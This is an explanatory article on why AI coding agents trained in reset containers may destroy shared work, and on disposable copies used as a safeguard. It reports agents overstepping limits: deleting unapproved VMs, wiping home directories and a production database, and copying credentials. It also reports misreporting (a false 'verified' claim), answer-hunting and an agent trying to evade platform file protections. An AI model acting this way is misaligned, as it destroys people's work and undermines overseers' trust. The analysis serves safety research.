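# Disposable copies in deployment versus training on persistent shared state for AI agents

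## Training containers, live systems and two ways to bring them closer

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses actions. It runs a command or edits a file, reads the output, uses it to choose the next action, and repeats this until it declares the task finished. *Scaling Environments for LLM Agents in the Era of Learning from Interaction* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists programming, web navigation and long research assignments among the tasks agents already do.

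Developers train coding agents mostly in isolated computer environments that are deleted after a single attempt. Once deployed, the agents work on repositories, databases and unfinished files that other people still need, so a command that was harmless in training can destroy a week of somebody's work. Developers can deal with this mismatch in two broad ways. They can give the deployed agent a disposable copy, which it can change freely and anyone can delete without affecting the original. Or they can train the agent in environments where state persists or belongs to someone else, so that it learns caution.

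### Task, rollout, reward, update

A language model gets most of its knowledge from text and is trained as an agent later. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company, which makes an AI code editor, first extended the model's general training to improve its knowledge and coding ability, then applied large-scale reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely.

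Recordings of expert work are a poor substitute for an environment the agent can act in. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* points out that a recording holds only one sequence of actions and doesn't show what other actions would have led to. An agent that breaks a configuration file needs to see the resulting error message and try again.

*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides a training task for a coding agent into three parts: a written problem, a repository (a project's source code and its recorded history) and a verifier, the program that inspects the result and assigns the reward. The problems often come from real projects. For the model described in *GLM-5* (2026), developers collected bug reports and the code changes that resolved them. From these they extracted tests that fail before the change and pass after it, which show that the bug is gone, and tests that pass both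 before and after, which show that the change broke nothing those tests cover.

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. During a rollout, the harness, which is the software around the model, passes the model's commands to the environment and returns the output. When the agent stops, the verifier runs. In the set-up of Du and colleagues, it judges only the final state of the environment and returns 1 or 0 for the whole rollout. The training algorithm then makes an update, adjusting the model's numerical weights to make the actions in the better rollouts more likely. The next round of rollouts uses the updated model.

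Each training update uses many rollouts. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports 16 tasks with 64 rollouts each, or 1,024 attempts per batch. The smaller experiments in *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) used 16 tasks with 8 rollouts each, or 128 isolated environments at a time. Training this way improves agents on tasks similar to the training tasks. Du and colleagues trained one open model with three harnesses, and its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real repository bugs, rose with all three. With OpenHands, it rose from 64.0 to 70.4 per cent.

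### A fresh container for every rollout

A container is an isolated environment on a larger machine, with its own file system and limits on memory and processor time. A training container is one that developers create for a single rollout and discard afterwards. Some tasks need a small virtual machine instead, because ordinary containers share the core of the operating system with their host. The two differ little in what an agent can safely destroy, so this section uses "training container" for both.

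The fullest public account of such a system is *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It describes a platform on which a training program requests an environment, names the stored image to build it from, runs commands in it and then stops it. If the program doesn't stop it, the platform reclaims it when its time runs out. One unit of about 160 machines serves about 3 million environments on a typical day, for training and evaluation together, and has held about 380,000 at once.

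Developers reset the environment before each rollout, usually by deleting the container and building another from the same image. They do this mainly to keep the reward meaningful. If the second rollout of a task began with the files that the first had already repaired, the test would pass before the agent had done any work. The pipeline in *CodeMidas* (2026) relies on fresh containers even before training starts. It checks each task in six of them, two with the starting code and four with a reference solution, and keeps the task only if both runs on the starting code fail and all four runs with the solution pass. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey, lists reproducibility among the benefits of isolation, since developers can replay the same change under comparable conditions.

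Leftover files cause a related problem because they may contain the answer. Agents on DeepSeek's platform searched logs and internal communication channels for answers, and its operators now remove anything left over from building a task before they save the image.

Agents in training also break things, often through ordinary mistakes. Huang and colleagues at DeepSeek describe one that searched every file from the root directory down, read a special system file and crashed the operating system's kernel. They also describe one that ran a command that prints the same line forever, which left the platform storing tens of gigabytes of output. Isolation did not contain every such accident, but the containers held nobody's project.

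### Four properties that change in deployment

Live state consists of files, databases and services that persist after the agent stops and that other people or programs rely on. A system that holds live state differs from a training container in four ways.

| Property | Training container | Live system |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | State lasts until the rollout ends | State remains after the agent stops |
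| Ownership | Everything in it exists for the task | Much of it belongs to other people |
| Change by others | Usually none | Possible at any moment |
| Effects beyond the machine | Developers block or restrict them | Messages, purchases and calls to outside services can get out |

The table simplifies a little, because training containers do keep state during a rollout. Edited files and installed packages persist until the rollout ends, and DeepSeek's platform even preserves a paused environment when other work interrupts the training job. An agent can therefore learn that a mistake in its third command harms its tenth, but it never has to deal with the effects of its actions after the rollout ends. Lee (2026) observes in *The Training Grounds* that most academic benchmarks start every episode afresh, while business environments do not.

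Ownership is the hardest of the four to see from inside the machine. A file that a colleague changed an hour ago looks like any other, so the agent has little evidence of who changed it unless it checks the history or somebody tells it. In its published instructions for a coding agent, OpenAI (2025) warns that the agent "may be in a dirty git worktree", a working folder with uncommitted changes, and forbids it to revert changes it did not make unless the user asks.

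Huang and colleagues note in their survey that in most set-ups the environment stays frozen while the agent is not acting. They name one exception, a research platform from Meta on which scheduled and random events change the environment whether or not the agent does anything. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) criticizes synthetic training environments more broadly, because their users are always clear and helpful and their tools always work as expected. Real environments are imperfect, and the agent first encounters those imperfections in deployment.

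An external effect is one outside the state that can be copied or restored, such as a sent email or a call to a cloud provider. Training platforms restrict these effects closely, partly to stop agents from downloading the solution. A sample configuration from DeepSeek allows access to the public library of Python packages but blocks the JavaScript equivalent. Deployed agents began under similar restrictions but are losing them. OpenAI launched the cloud version of Codex, its coding agent, with no network access. Users then asked for some, for instance to install missing packages, and according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), they can now choose which sites the agent may reach for each project.

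Not every deployed agent works on a live system either. OpenAI's Codex can run locally, where it edits files on the user's own machine, or in the cloud, where it works on a clone of the repository in an isolated environment. The cloud version is much closer to training conditions.

### A colleague's uncommitted edits

Suppose a team shares a development server. A programmer on the team has spent the day changing several files in a repository there and has gone home without committing the changes. The project's settings point to a database that the whole team uses. Someone then starts an agent in the same folder and asks it to make a failing test pass.

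The agent tries a repair, makes the code worse, and decides to start again from a clean state. It types `git reset --hard`.

Git stores the project's history as a series of commits, which are snapshots of all the files it tracks. A programmer edits the actual files in the working directory and assembles the next commit in an area called the index. The colleague's changes exist only in the working directory. *Reset Demystified*, a chapter of Git's own handbook, explains `git reset` in steps. The command first moves the current branch to the commit the user names, or leaves it at the latest commit if the user names none. It then makes the index match that commit. With the `--hard` option, it also makes the working directory match, overwriting the files there without checking whether they contain uncommitted work.

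The colleague's edits are gone. The handbook calls this "one of the very few cases where Git will actually destroy data", and says that an uncommitted version can't be recovered. *git-reset(1)* adds that the command also deletes untracked files that are in the way of the files it restores. Switching branches with `git checkout` is safer because Git first checks for changed files.

A Git reset doesn't affect the shared database. If the agent's first attempt deleted rows or altered a table, the change remains, and the agent may well proceed as though it had undone everything.

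In a training container, the same command is good practice. The working directory holds only the task's files and the agent's changes to them, so the reset discards only the agent's own failed attempt. If the task includes a database, it is inside the container and is deleted with it. The agent starts again and finds the repair, and the verifier runs the tests and gives a reward of 1.

In a worse case, the test is failing because of the colleague's half-finished edits. Then `git reset --hard` alone makes it pass, and the agent has done what was literally requested. The lost edits are a side effect, a change that the task did not require, and a verifier that only runs the test cannot detect the loss.

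OpenAI includes `git reset --hard` in a short list of dangerous operations that an innocent request such as "reset the branch" can conceal. It also reports that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered user edits in the middle of a rollout. This is a developer's account of its own models and gives no figure, but it describes nearly the same situation.

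### Changing the workplace or changing the training

The case for disposable copies is that an agent trained on thousands of rollouts is good at working in an environment it can wreck, where `git reset --hard` is a sensible command, so its users should provide one. In the example, they would give it a worktree (a second working directory for the same repository) and a database branch (a writable copy of the team's database). The agent could then reset, delete and rebuild freely, and the colleague would find the original files untouched. Someone would review the result and bring over the parts worth keeping.

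On this view, disposable copies are attractive mainly because their protection does not depend on the agent's judgement. It works without retraining for a careless model, a model that misread the request, and next year's model. But the copy has to include the files that need protection. The local version of Codex runs in a sandbox that confines its edits to the current workspace, which protects the rest of the computer but not the colleague's files, because they are inside the workspace. A separate worktree would protect them, and OpenAI's *Worktrees* documentation describes how a user can request one for each new session. Training and deployment can also share infrastructure. Cursor adapted the virtual-machine system behind its Background Agents product to run the reinforcement learning for its Composer model, and says that this unified the training and deployment environments.

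Advocates of different training want to change the agent's habit of discarding other people's work. They argue that the agent does this because its training never gave it a reason to look first, and that giving it a copy to work in doesn't change the habit. Copies also require somebody to foresee every place where the agent might do harm and duplicate each one in advance. An agent that has learned to check for unfamiliar changes, leave them alone and ask does so in every system it works in, including those that nobody has copied or could copy. It would also be more useful to the team members who need to work beside it.

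OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex in this way. During rollouts, a "user model" made edits that conflicted with the agent's own, and the agent received positive reinforcement if it did not revert them. Such a model or script is called a simulated colleague. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* argues for learning from real use. The person who directs the agent is much harder to simulate than a computer, so a simulated user always introduces some error into training. Learning from real users in real environments removes that source of error.

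A developer can combine the two approaches. An agent that has trained with a simulated colleague can still work in a separate worktree, where a mistake does little harm, and it will encounter a real colleague's edits when someone merges the two versions. OpenAI already does this to some extent. The model it trained against conflicting edits also runs on a clone of the user's repository in the cloud version of Codex.

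## What an agent learns when every run is reset

Advocates of changing how agents are trained argue that agents destroy other people's work because they trained in containers where destruction had no consequences. Part of this argument is easy to check, because simple arithmetic shows that an algorithm that rewards only the finished task reinforces a successful run that destroyed something as strongly as a careful one, and sometimes more strongly. It is much less certain that this explains what deployed agents have done to real files.

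### A reward that checks only the task

Let $s_T$ be the final state of a training container, including every file, running program and database row. An end-state reward, $R(s_T)$, depends only on that state. In a typical coding task, the reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.

The tests depend on only a small part of the state, $x_T$, and not on the rest, $y_T$. The code under repair and the packages it imports belong to $x_T$, while a colleague's notes in the next folder belong to $y_T$. Since only $x_T$ affects the reward, the agent gets the same reward whether it leaves the notes alone, overwrites them or deletes them.

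Training with this reward teaches some care. An agent that deletes a package its code imports will fail the tests, so it learns to protect whatever the tests need. But the reward carries little information about how the agent got its result. Huang and colleagues at DeepSeek, whose agents searched for leaked answers, conclude that checks on the final output can't reliably show whether an agent solved a task as intended.

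Damage to $y_T$ goes unpunished because the verifier doesn't inspect $y_T$ and because the reset discards it before the damage can affect later rollouts. Developers can change either without the other. A verifier could compare the files before and after a rollout and deduct points for damage, even if the platform then deletes the container. Or developers could stop resetting and keep the task-only reward. A deleted file might then make a later rollout fail, but an algorithm that scores each rollout separately would penalize the later rollout and leave the one that deleted the file with its full reward.

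### Four attempts at the colleague's repository

Group relative policy optimization, a common algorithm for training language models, has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares the results. It gives each rollout an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for rollout $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The update makes the actions in a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

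Suppose a developer copies the team's shared folder, including a colleague's uncommitted edits, into a training container. The agent's task is to make a failing test pass, and the verifier runs only that test. The agent makes four attempts.

| Rollout | What the agent does | Colleague's edits | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful success | Runs `git status`, notices edits it did not make and repairs the bug around them | Intact | 1 | +1 |
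| Destructive success | Makes the code worse, runs `git reset --hard` and then repairs the bug | Lost | 1 | +1 |
| Careful failure | Runs `git status`, works around the edits but misdiagnoses the bug | Intact | 0 | −1 |
| Plain failure | Tries one wrong repair and stops | Intact | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each failure (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. Some programs calculate the standard deviation with a slightly different formula and get ±0.87, but the two successes still have equal advantages. The update reinforces both equally, although one of them destroyed a day's work.

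The verifier gives one score for the whole rollout, so the algorithm applies the same advantage to every action in it. `git reset --hard` gets the same +1 as the repair that fixed the bug. `git status` gets +1 in the careful success and −1 in the careful failure. Training on this group therefore makes the reset more likely and has no clear effect on whether the agent runs `git status` first.

If all four attempts had succeeded, every reward would equal the mean, so every attempt would have an advantage of zero. The agent would learn nothing from the group, and if half of its successes were destructive before the update, about half would still be destructive afterwards.

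### When the shortcut earns more

Careful work often takes longer because the agent has to look for unfamiliar changes, read them and perhaps save a copy before it starts. Suppose the careful success needs 14 steps and the destructive one needs 9, and the developer stops every rollout after 12. The careful rollout now runs out of steps and gets 0, so the rewards are 0, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.43. The destructive success has an advantage of +1.73 and the other three rollouts have −0.58 each, so the careful rollout, which was two steps from finishing its repair, gets the same penalty as the one that gave up.

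The shortcut may also succeed more often, because repairing a program around somebody's half-finished edits is usually harder than repairing the last committed version. In a larger group, 10 careful rollouts might produce 5 successes and 10 destructive ones might produce 8. The mean reward is then 0.65 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so the careful rollouts have an average advantage of −0.31 and the destructive ones +0.31. The update therefore makes the careful approach less likely overall, even though it worked half the time.

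More generally, if careful rollouts succeed with probability $p_c$ and destructive ones with probability $p_d$, the difference between their average advantages is

$$\frac{p_d - p_c}{\sigma}$$

This expression doesn't include the value of the lost work, so the destructive approach gains the same amount whether it discards one blank line or a month of edits. The gain is largest when the colleague's edits make the test fail, because discarding them then always works.

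Ordinary training containers contain no colleague's edits, so the agent has no occasion to learn there that other people's work is worthless. It may still learn that resetting is harmless and that checking first is wasteful, because checking uses up a step and never reveals a reason to stop. How far it carries this over to a shared server depends on how it generalizes, which can't be worked out from the arithmetic. The model has also read many warnings between programmers about this command.

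### How platforms make resets cheap

DeepSeek's training platform, DSec, can create more than 5,000 isolated environments per second, and a single training or evaluation job may request 32,000 of them. Copying a whole operating system and repository for each one would be very slow, so Huang and colleagues build each container from read-only layers. A base image supplies the operating system, a workspace supplies the task's repository, and one or more toolkits supply the programs the agent uses. The file system combines these layers into what looks like one ordinary directory tree and sends everything the agent writes to a writable layer on top.

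A deletion in training often leaves the original files intact. If an agent removes the repository, the file system marks those files as deleted in a writable layer, and the originals stay in the read-only layers beneath it. The next rollout can start from the same read-only layers with an empty writable layer on top.

The platform saves more by loading files only when an agent opens them. In samples from five programming languages, environments read between 4 and 13 per cent of the data in their images. In a test with 8,192 containers on ten machines, this method finished all tasks in about 35 minutes, while downloading each image in full beforehand took more than an hour. Agents spend most of their time waiting for the model to produce the next command, and about 90 per cent of environments use at most 5 per cent of the processor capacity they request. One machine has run 3,200 containers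 at once.

The median container lasts 17.4 minutes, although one in a hundred lasts more than three hours. Developers don't have to discard its state when it ends, because the platform can save an environment's disk as a snapshot and restore it as a new environment. DeepSeek uses this to let agents build training environments for other agents. Snapshots could also carry the damage from one rollout into the next.

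Some accidents reach beyond the container. In one security task on DSec, an agent crashed its own kernel by running attack commands inside its container instead of sending them to a separate target machine. Another agent tried to get around the platform's file protections and corrupted the file system so badly that it shut down. These accidents cause problems for the operators, but an end-state reward discourages them only if they stop the agent's rollout from passing the tests.

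For agents that operate websites and desktop programs, even a layered container duplicates a lot, because each rollout starts its own web server, database and other software. *CUA-Sandbox* (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) shares one running copy of the software among rollouts and gives each rollout a private "state capsule" for its database changes, files and browser profile. The capsules use copy-on-write, which duplicates data only when a rollout changes it. With a 3.6-gigabyte shopping database, creating a capsule took 0.07 seconds with copy-on-write and 5.5 seconds without it.

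To reset an environment, the system stops accepting requests for it and waits for those already running to finish. It then prepares a clean capsule from the unchanged original and switches to it in one step. When Yan and colleagues switched capsules without waiting, requests mixed old and new state in all 100 trials of a stress test, compared with none under the full procedure.

They compared the system with conventional Docker containers on VisualWebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, with eight environments running at once.

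| Measure | Docker | CUA-Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation time | 10.4 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Time for the whole batch | 44.8 seconds | 7.2 seconds |
| Memory per environment | 1,745 MiB | 190 MiB |
| Additional storage per environment | 6,504 MiB | 13 MiB |

The batch ran about six times as fast. Another set of web tasks ran about 2.2 times as fast, and desktop tasks ran 3.1 times as fast. The speedup for resets alone ranged from 7.3 times on one site to almost none on another.

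Yan and colleagues state their isolation requirement in a formula. If $W_i$ is everything that environment $i$ can write to, then for any two different environments

$$W_i \cap W_j = \emptyset$$

During training, no environment can write to anything that another can write to. This isolation makes parallel training reliable, but a shared development server lacks it, since the agent and a colleague can write to the same files. An agent trained in isolated environments never encounters another user's work during a rollout, no matter how many rollouts it completes.

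### GPT-5.6 inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of three models, contains some of the most detailed evidence on how a deployed coding agent oversteps. OpenAI took the openings of real internal coding sessions and had both the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the older GPT-5.5 continue each one from the same point, to predict how Sol would behave when OpenAI's own staff used it.

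Many commands in the continuations would have changed the real systems, so OpenAI used another model to simulate the tools' responses instead. That model had access to a container with the codebase as it stood in the original conversation, records of earlier tool calls, read-only connections to other services and the rest of the original session. To check realism, OpenAI asked Sol to tell the real session from the simulated one. Sol picked the simulated one 42 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the two were indistinguishable.

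A monitoring program then graded the last turn of each continuation from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Severity 4 requires the action to be part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI has not observed Sol doing this.

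Sol took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored real internal use. It charts the rates and describes them as low in absolute terms. For a rough sense of scale, eido-askayo (2026), a blogger who summarized the previous model's system card, gives a severity-3 rate of 0.01 per cent for both models compared there, but OpenAI warns that the severity levels in the two reports are not directly comparable.

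One case comes from the monitor's summaries of real internal traffic. A user authorized Sol to delete three remote virtual machines (numbered 1, 2 and 3 in the summary). Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead without asking, stopped the programs running on them and force-removed their worktrees. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost, and stopped after the user objected.

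A worktree is a convenient disposable copy only while everything of value in it also exists elsewhere. Git normally won't remove a worktree that contains uncommitted changes, but the force option overrides this. Forcing the removal would seldom matter in a training container, but on machine 6 it may have destroyed someone's work.

### The July deletions

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published on 26 June, warned that the new models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. The full public release followed on 9 July.

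On 10 July, the investor Matt Shumer reported that Sol had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home directory before he stopped it. According to *Incident 1671* in the AI Incident Database, he was using Codex in a high-autonomy mode for a cleanup task. A second agent, which was supposed to review the work, reportedly misread the location of the home directory and ran `rm -rf` on it, a command that deletes a folder and everything inside it without asking for confirmation.

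Three days later, the developer Bruno Lemos reported the loss of a production database, one that serves a product's real users. Vaughan (2026) writes in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that Sol had run "destructive integration tests" without being asked. Integration tests check whether the parts of a program work together. They often empty and rebuild a database so that each test starts from known data, which is normal on a test database.

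Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, said in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces that OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that deletions most commonly happened when users gave Codex full access to the computer and ran it without a sandbox or automatic review. According to Sottiaux, the model tried to change `$HOME` to point to a temporary directory, made "an honest mistake" and deleted the real home directory.

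`$HOME` is a variable that holds the location of the user's home directory, where many programs keep their settings. A developer can test a program without disturbing those settings by pointing the variable at an empty temporary folder and deleting the folder afterwards. This is easy to get wrong because a command such as `HOME=/tmp/test npm test` changes the variable for that command only. If the agent then runs `rm -rf "$HOME"` separately to clean up, the shell substitutes the real home directory. OpenAI did not publish the exact commands, so this is only one way the mistake could have happened. However it happened, the agent was trying to work in a disposable directory and deleted the wrong one.

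The explanation fits Shumer's case well but Lemos's hardly at all, since confusion about a home directory would not normally lead an agent to run integration tests on a production database. Vaughan writes that every reported deletion in July happened in full-access mode without a sandbox, while OpenAI said only that this was the most common situation. Neither gives the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong, so we can't calculate the rate of deletions from these reports.

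Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports that Sottiaux announced three measures: new instructions to the model, more guidance towards safer permission settings, and extra safeguards in the software around the model. He also promised a detailed post-mortem. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), citing The Decoder, reports that by 20 August OpenAI had changed Codex so that a deletion command checks its target before it runs.

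That repair doesn't depend on the model having learned anything. Indeed, in August OpenAI released updated versions of Sol and of Luna, the family's smallest model, but noted that the July versions remained in use in Codex.

### Habit, overeagerness or mistake

Several of these reports fit the theory that agents learn bad habits in disposable containers. According to eido-askayo, one of the behaviours OpenAI noted in GPT-5.5 was "acting as though pre-existing work was its own". That is a sound assumption in a training container, where emptying a database before running tests is also sound.

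In the system card, OpenAI instead attributes misaligned behaviour in coding mainly to overeagerness to finish the task and to the model's assumption that it may do anything the user hasn't explicitly and unambiguously prohibited. OpenAI suspects that part of the increase in Sol comes from greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, and found that instructions urging the model to persist can make the problem worse.

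These explanations are partly compatible with the theory about containers. "Overeager" describes what the model does but doesn't explain why training produced such a model. Rewarding finished tasks would probably favour persistence. Permissive reading also works well in a container, where the platform blocks what it forbids and the agent can safely try everything else.

But a task-only reward could produce the same traits without any resets, and some of the evidence supports this. OpenAI's other two examples from internal use involve no deletion. Sol copied access credentials between machines to restart a job, and it updated a research draft to say that an equation had been verified, despite having information that it hadn't been. Discarding containers doesn't obviously teach a model to make false claims, but a verifier that checks for little beyond a finished result might well encourage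 both the credential copying and the false claim.

The increase from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 is also hard to reconcile with the theory. If OpenAI trained both models in disposable containers, the resets alone can't explain the difference. More training of the same kind might have strengthened the habit, but the card's section on training doesn't mention environments. OpenAI had even trained GPT-5.6 specifically to leave users' changes alone, and Sol did so in 83 per cent of test tasks.

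In tests where a coding agent finds changes that it should protect, OpenAI reports that Sol wrote more explicitly in its reasoning than GPT-5.5 did about its plans to delete, revert or modify existing work. This made its destructive behaviour easier to detect, and OpenAI cautions that it doesn't necessarily mean the behaviour became more frequent. It does suggest that Sol sometimes noticed the existing work and went ahead anyway. A learned belief that such work is expendable could explain those cases, but a habit of not looking for it wouldn't.

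Some deletions can be explained without reference to how the agent was trained. *Data as Code* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a Windows user who asked Codex on 4 August to audit files from earlier sessions and lost the whole home directory. A saved session file contained the text of Codex's own safety instructions, which included the deletion command, and the command shell mistakenly executed that text as code. Reports of data loss also predate GPT-5.6. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user of an earlier model reports asking Codex to remove unnecessary files from one project and losing about 700 gigabytes from across the drive. Nobody has verified that account, and it gives no cause.

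Even an honest mistake can be connected to training. Agents usually clean up last, after completing the repair. If an agent in a training container deletes the wrong directory at that point, and the tests need nothing in it, the reward is still 1. Training would correct the same mistake if it came earlier and broke the repair. Task-only rewards may therefore leave an agent least practised at cleanup, the step where Sol's mistake happened, without making the agent inclined to destroy things.

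None of these sources isolates the effect of resets. OpenAI compared two models that differ in many ways. Yan and colleagues came closer by training the same small model in two kinds of environment with matched budgets, rewards and settings. The model's success rate on desktop tasks rose by 3.88 percentage points with CUA-Sandbox and 3.87 with Docker. But both kinds of environment reset between rollouts, and they measured completed tasks, not damage.

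A direct test would require training four copies of one model, two with resets and two without. In each pair, one copy would be rewarded only for completing the task, while the other would also lose points for damage. The researchers would then give all four a folder containing somebody's uncommitted edits and count how often the edits survived. If resets matter in themselves, the copy trained without them should preserve more edits even under the task-only reward. But without resets, the rollouts in a group may start from different states, and an agent's group-relative advantage would then depend partly on how the previous agent left the files.

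A developer could get part of the answer without training a new model, by giving the same folder to saved versions of an existing one from before, during and after reinforcement learning. If the early version checks for other people's edits and the later ones increasingly don't, reinforcement learning is the likely cause, though the comparison could not separate the effect of the resets from that of the reward. If the early version discards other people's edits just as often as the later ones, the habit probably has another cause.

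## How deployed agents are given disposable copies

Even if an agent has learned to run `git reset --hard` without checking first, its user can make the command harmless by starting the agent in a disposable copy. The copy might be a Git worktree, a copy-on-write view of a folder, or a whole container or virtual machine, usually with a database branch if the project uses a database. These copies differ in how much they duplicate and in how the agent's work gets back to the original.

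### Worktrees and database branches

When a user creates a worktree, Git writes the project's files from a chosen commit into a new folder and gives that folder its own branch and index. The new folder shares the project's history through a small pointer to the original `.git` directory, so a commit made in one folder is immediately available in the other. The user can then start an agent in the new folder.

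Git builds the worktree's folder from a commit, so it leaves out anything uncommitted, such as installed packages, private settings files and a colleague's unfinished edits. Some commands still affect both the worktree and the original folder because they share a history. For example, `git branch -D` deletes a branch for both.

A worktree does not copy the database. Neon, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases, publishes a guide to pairing each worktree with a database branch. Neon stores data separately from the server programs that answer queries, so a new branch can start by reading its parent's data and store only what changes. According to the company, creating a branch takes about a second and uses no extra storage at first. Each branch has its own address. Programs commonly read their database's address from a setting called `DATABASE_URL`, so changing that setting switches the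 agent to another branch.

Neon wrote the guide for people who run several agents at once and whose agents overwrite each other's files and test data. The same problem arises when an agent and a colleague share a server.

### The colleague's edits, command by command

Take the programmer who went home leaving uncommitted edits on the development server, and suppose that the team's database is hosted by Neon. The person who wants the failing test repaired has installed Neon's script as a Git hook, a program that Git runs automatically at a particular moment. They type:

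```
git worktree add -b fix-test ../fix-test
```

Git creates a branch called `fix-test` and a folder of the same name next to the original, then fills the folder from the last commit. The colleague's edits stay where they were.

The hook now copies the project's settings file, `.env`, into the new folder, because Git doesn't copy uncommitted files. It then runs `neon branches create --name fix-test`, gets the new branch's address from Neon and writes that address into the copied file as `DATABASE_URL`.

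The script creates the folder, including a copy of the team's `.env` file, before it creates the Neon branch. If Neon can't create the branch, perhaps because the team has reached its limit, the script stops with an error, and the copied `.env` still contains the address of the team's real database. An agent started in that folder would have a copy of the code but live access to the data. The copied file also includes the key that manages the whole Neon project, so the agent has a credential it doesn't need even when the set-up succeeds.

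Suppose the set-up works and the user starts the agent in `../fix-test`. The agent tries a repair, deletes some rows from a table, makes the code worse and runs `git reset --hard`. Git moves only the `fix-test` branch and overwrites only the files in that folder. The deleted rows are missing from the agent's database branch but still present in the team's. Both copies are needed because the worktree protects only the colleague's edits and the database branch protects only the team's rows.

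A Git reset doesn't affect databases, so someone has to delete the database branch and create another to restore the copy's rows.

Eventually the agent finds the repair and commits it to `fix-test`. Someone reads the changes, returns to the original folder and types:

```
git merge fix-test
git worktree remove ../fix-test
neon branches delete fix-test --project-id $NEON_PROJECT_ID
```

The first command merges the repair into the main line of the project. If the agent changed a file that also contains the colleague's uncommitted edits, Git blocks the merge until somebody commits those edits or sets them aside. If the agent and the colleague changed different files, the merge normally goes through and the colleague's edits stay in place. The other commands delete both copies. To reject the agent's work, the user skips the merge and runs only the delete commands, adding Git's force option if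 the agent left anything uncommitted.

Neon's procedure merges only code. The agent's changes to the database disappear with the database branch, which is what the team wants for deleted rows but not for a new column that the repair depends on. The agent has to write a change like the new column as a migration, a script that alters the database's structure and is stored with the code. The team then runs the migration on the real database. Other products can merge data too. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mentions one of them, Dolt, a database with Git-like commands.

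If the test was failing because of the colleague's half-finished edits, it will pass in the worktree, which doesn't include them, and the agent will have nothing to repair. That is useful to know, but it isn't the help the user asked for.

### Copying the folder as it stands

A copy-on-write file system can give the agent the folder exactly as the colleague left it. A user can layer a real project the way DeepSeek layers its training containers, with the original folder as the read-only layer. The agent finds the uncommitted edits, installed packages and settings at the usual location, but everything it writes goes into a separate layer. Linux doesn't support changes to the original folder while the layers are mounted together, so this works better when the colleague isn't editing the project.

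ZFS, a file system with copy-on-write built in, avoids that difficulty by taking a snapshot first. The snapshot records which blocks of data make up the files at that moment, without copying them. The agent can then work on a writable version of the snapshot while the colleague keeps using the original.

Ordinary layering duplicates a whole file the first time the agent changes any part of it. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a file system that can share parts of files, so a small edit duplicates only the 4-kilobyte blocks it touches. For real agent edits to files of 128 to 256 kibibytes, this reduced the data written per edit from about 320 to 174 kibibytes.

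Discarding the agent's work means deleting its layer. Accepting the work takes more care than it does with a worktree. If the agent runs `git reset --hard` in a layered copy, the colleague's edits vanish from the copy, and the layer records the older versions of those files as changes. Copying every changed file back would then destroy the edits in the original too, so the reviewer has to pick out the files that belong to the repair.

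BranchFS, which Dong and colleagues describe as a prototype, lets agents explore several branches of a folder and accepts whichever branch is committed first.

### A separate computer for every task

A container or virtual machine isolates more than a folder does, because it also gives the agent its own home directory, temporary files and running programs. The harness sends the agent's commands into this environment, and the user takes out whatever is worth keeping.

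Cloud coding agents are the clearest example because they start every task in a fresh container that holds nothing irreplaceable. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), in the original version of Codex, the platform cloned the user's repository into a container, installed the software the project needed, and then cut off internet access before the model took control.

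When the agent finished, the user received a log of its commands and a diff, a line-by-line record of its changes. The user could turn the diff into a pull request for teammates to review before merging, or copy it to another machine for testing. If the agent deleted a file from the container's home directory, the deletion did not appear in the diff and so affected no one.

OpenAI listed the harms this arrangement prevented. An agent with network access could cause "accidental data destruction from a remote database or environment", and one running on the user's computer could destroy data in any directory it could write to. Fourteen months later, Codex users who had given the agent full access to their machines reported losses of both kinds.

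In the running example, a cloud agent would clone the repository from GitHub, which doesn't have the colleague's edits. It also couldn't connect to the team's database, so any test that needed a database would have to use one inside the container.

On 3 June 2025, less than three weeks after launching Codex, OpenAI began to allow internet access during tasks, according to an update to its *Introducing Codex* (2025). This made remote systems reachable again.

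In Latent Space's podcast interview *ChatGPT Codex*, the product lead Alexander Embiricos recalls two reasons his team thought of giving the agent its own computer. Users initially wanted to run it on their own files, where it wasn't safe to let it act freely, and the team wanted the model to work for longer and do more without stopping for approval.

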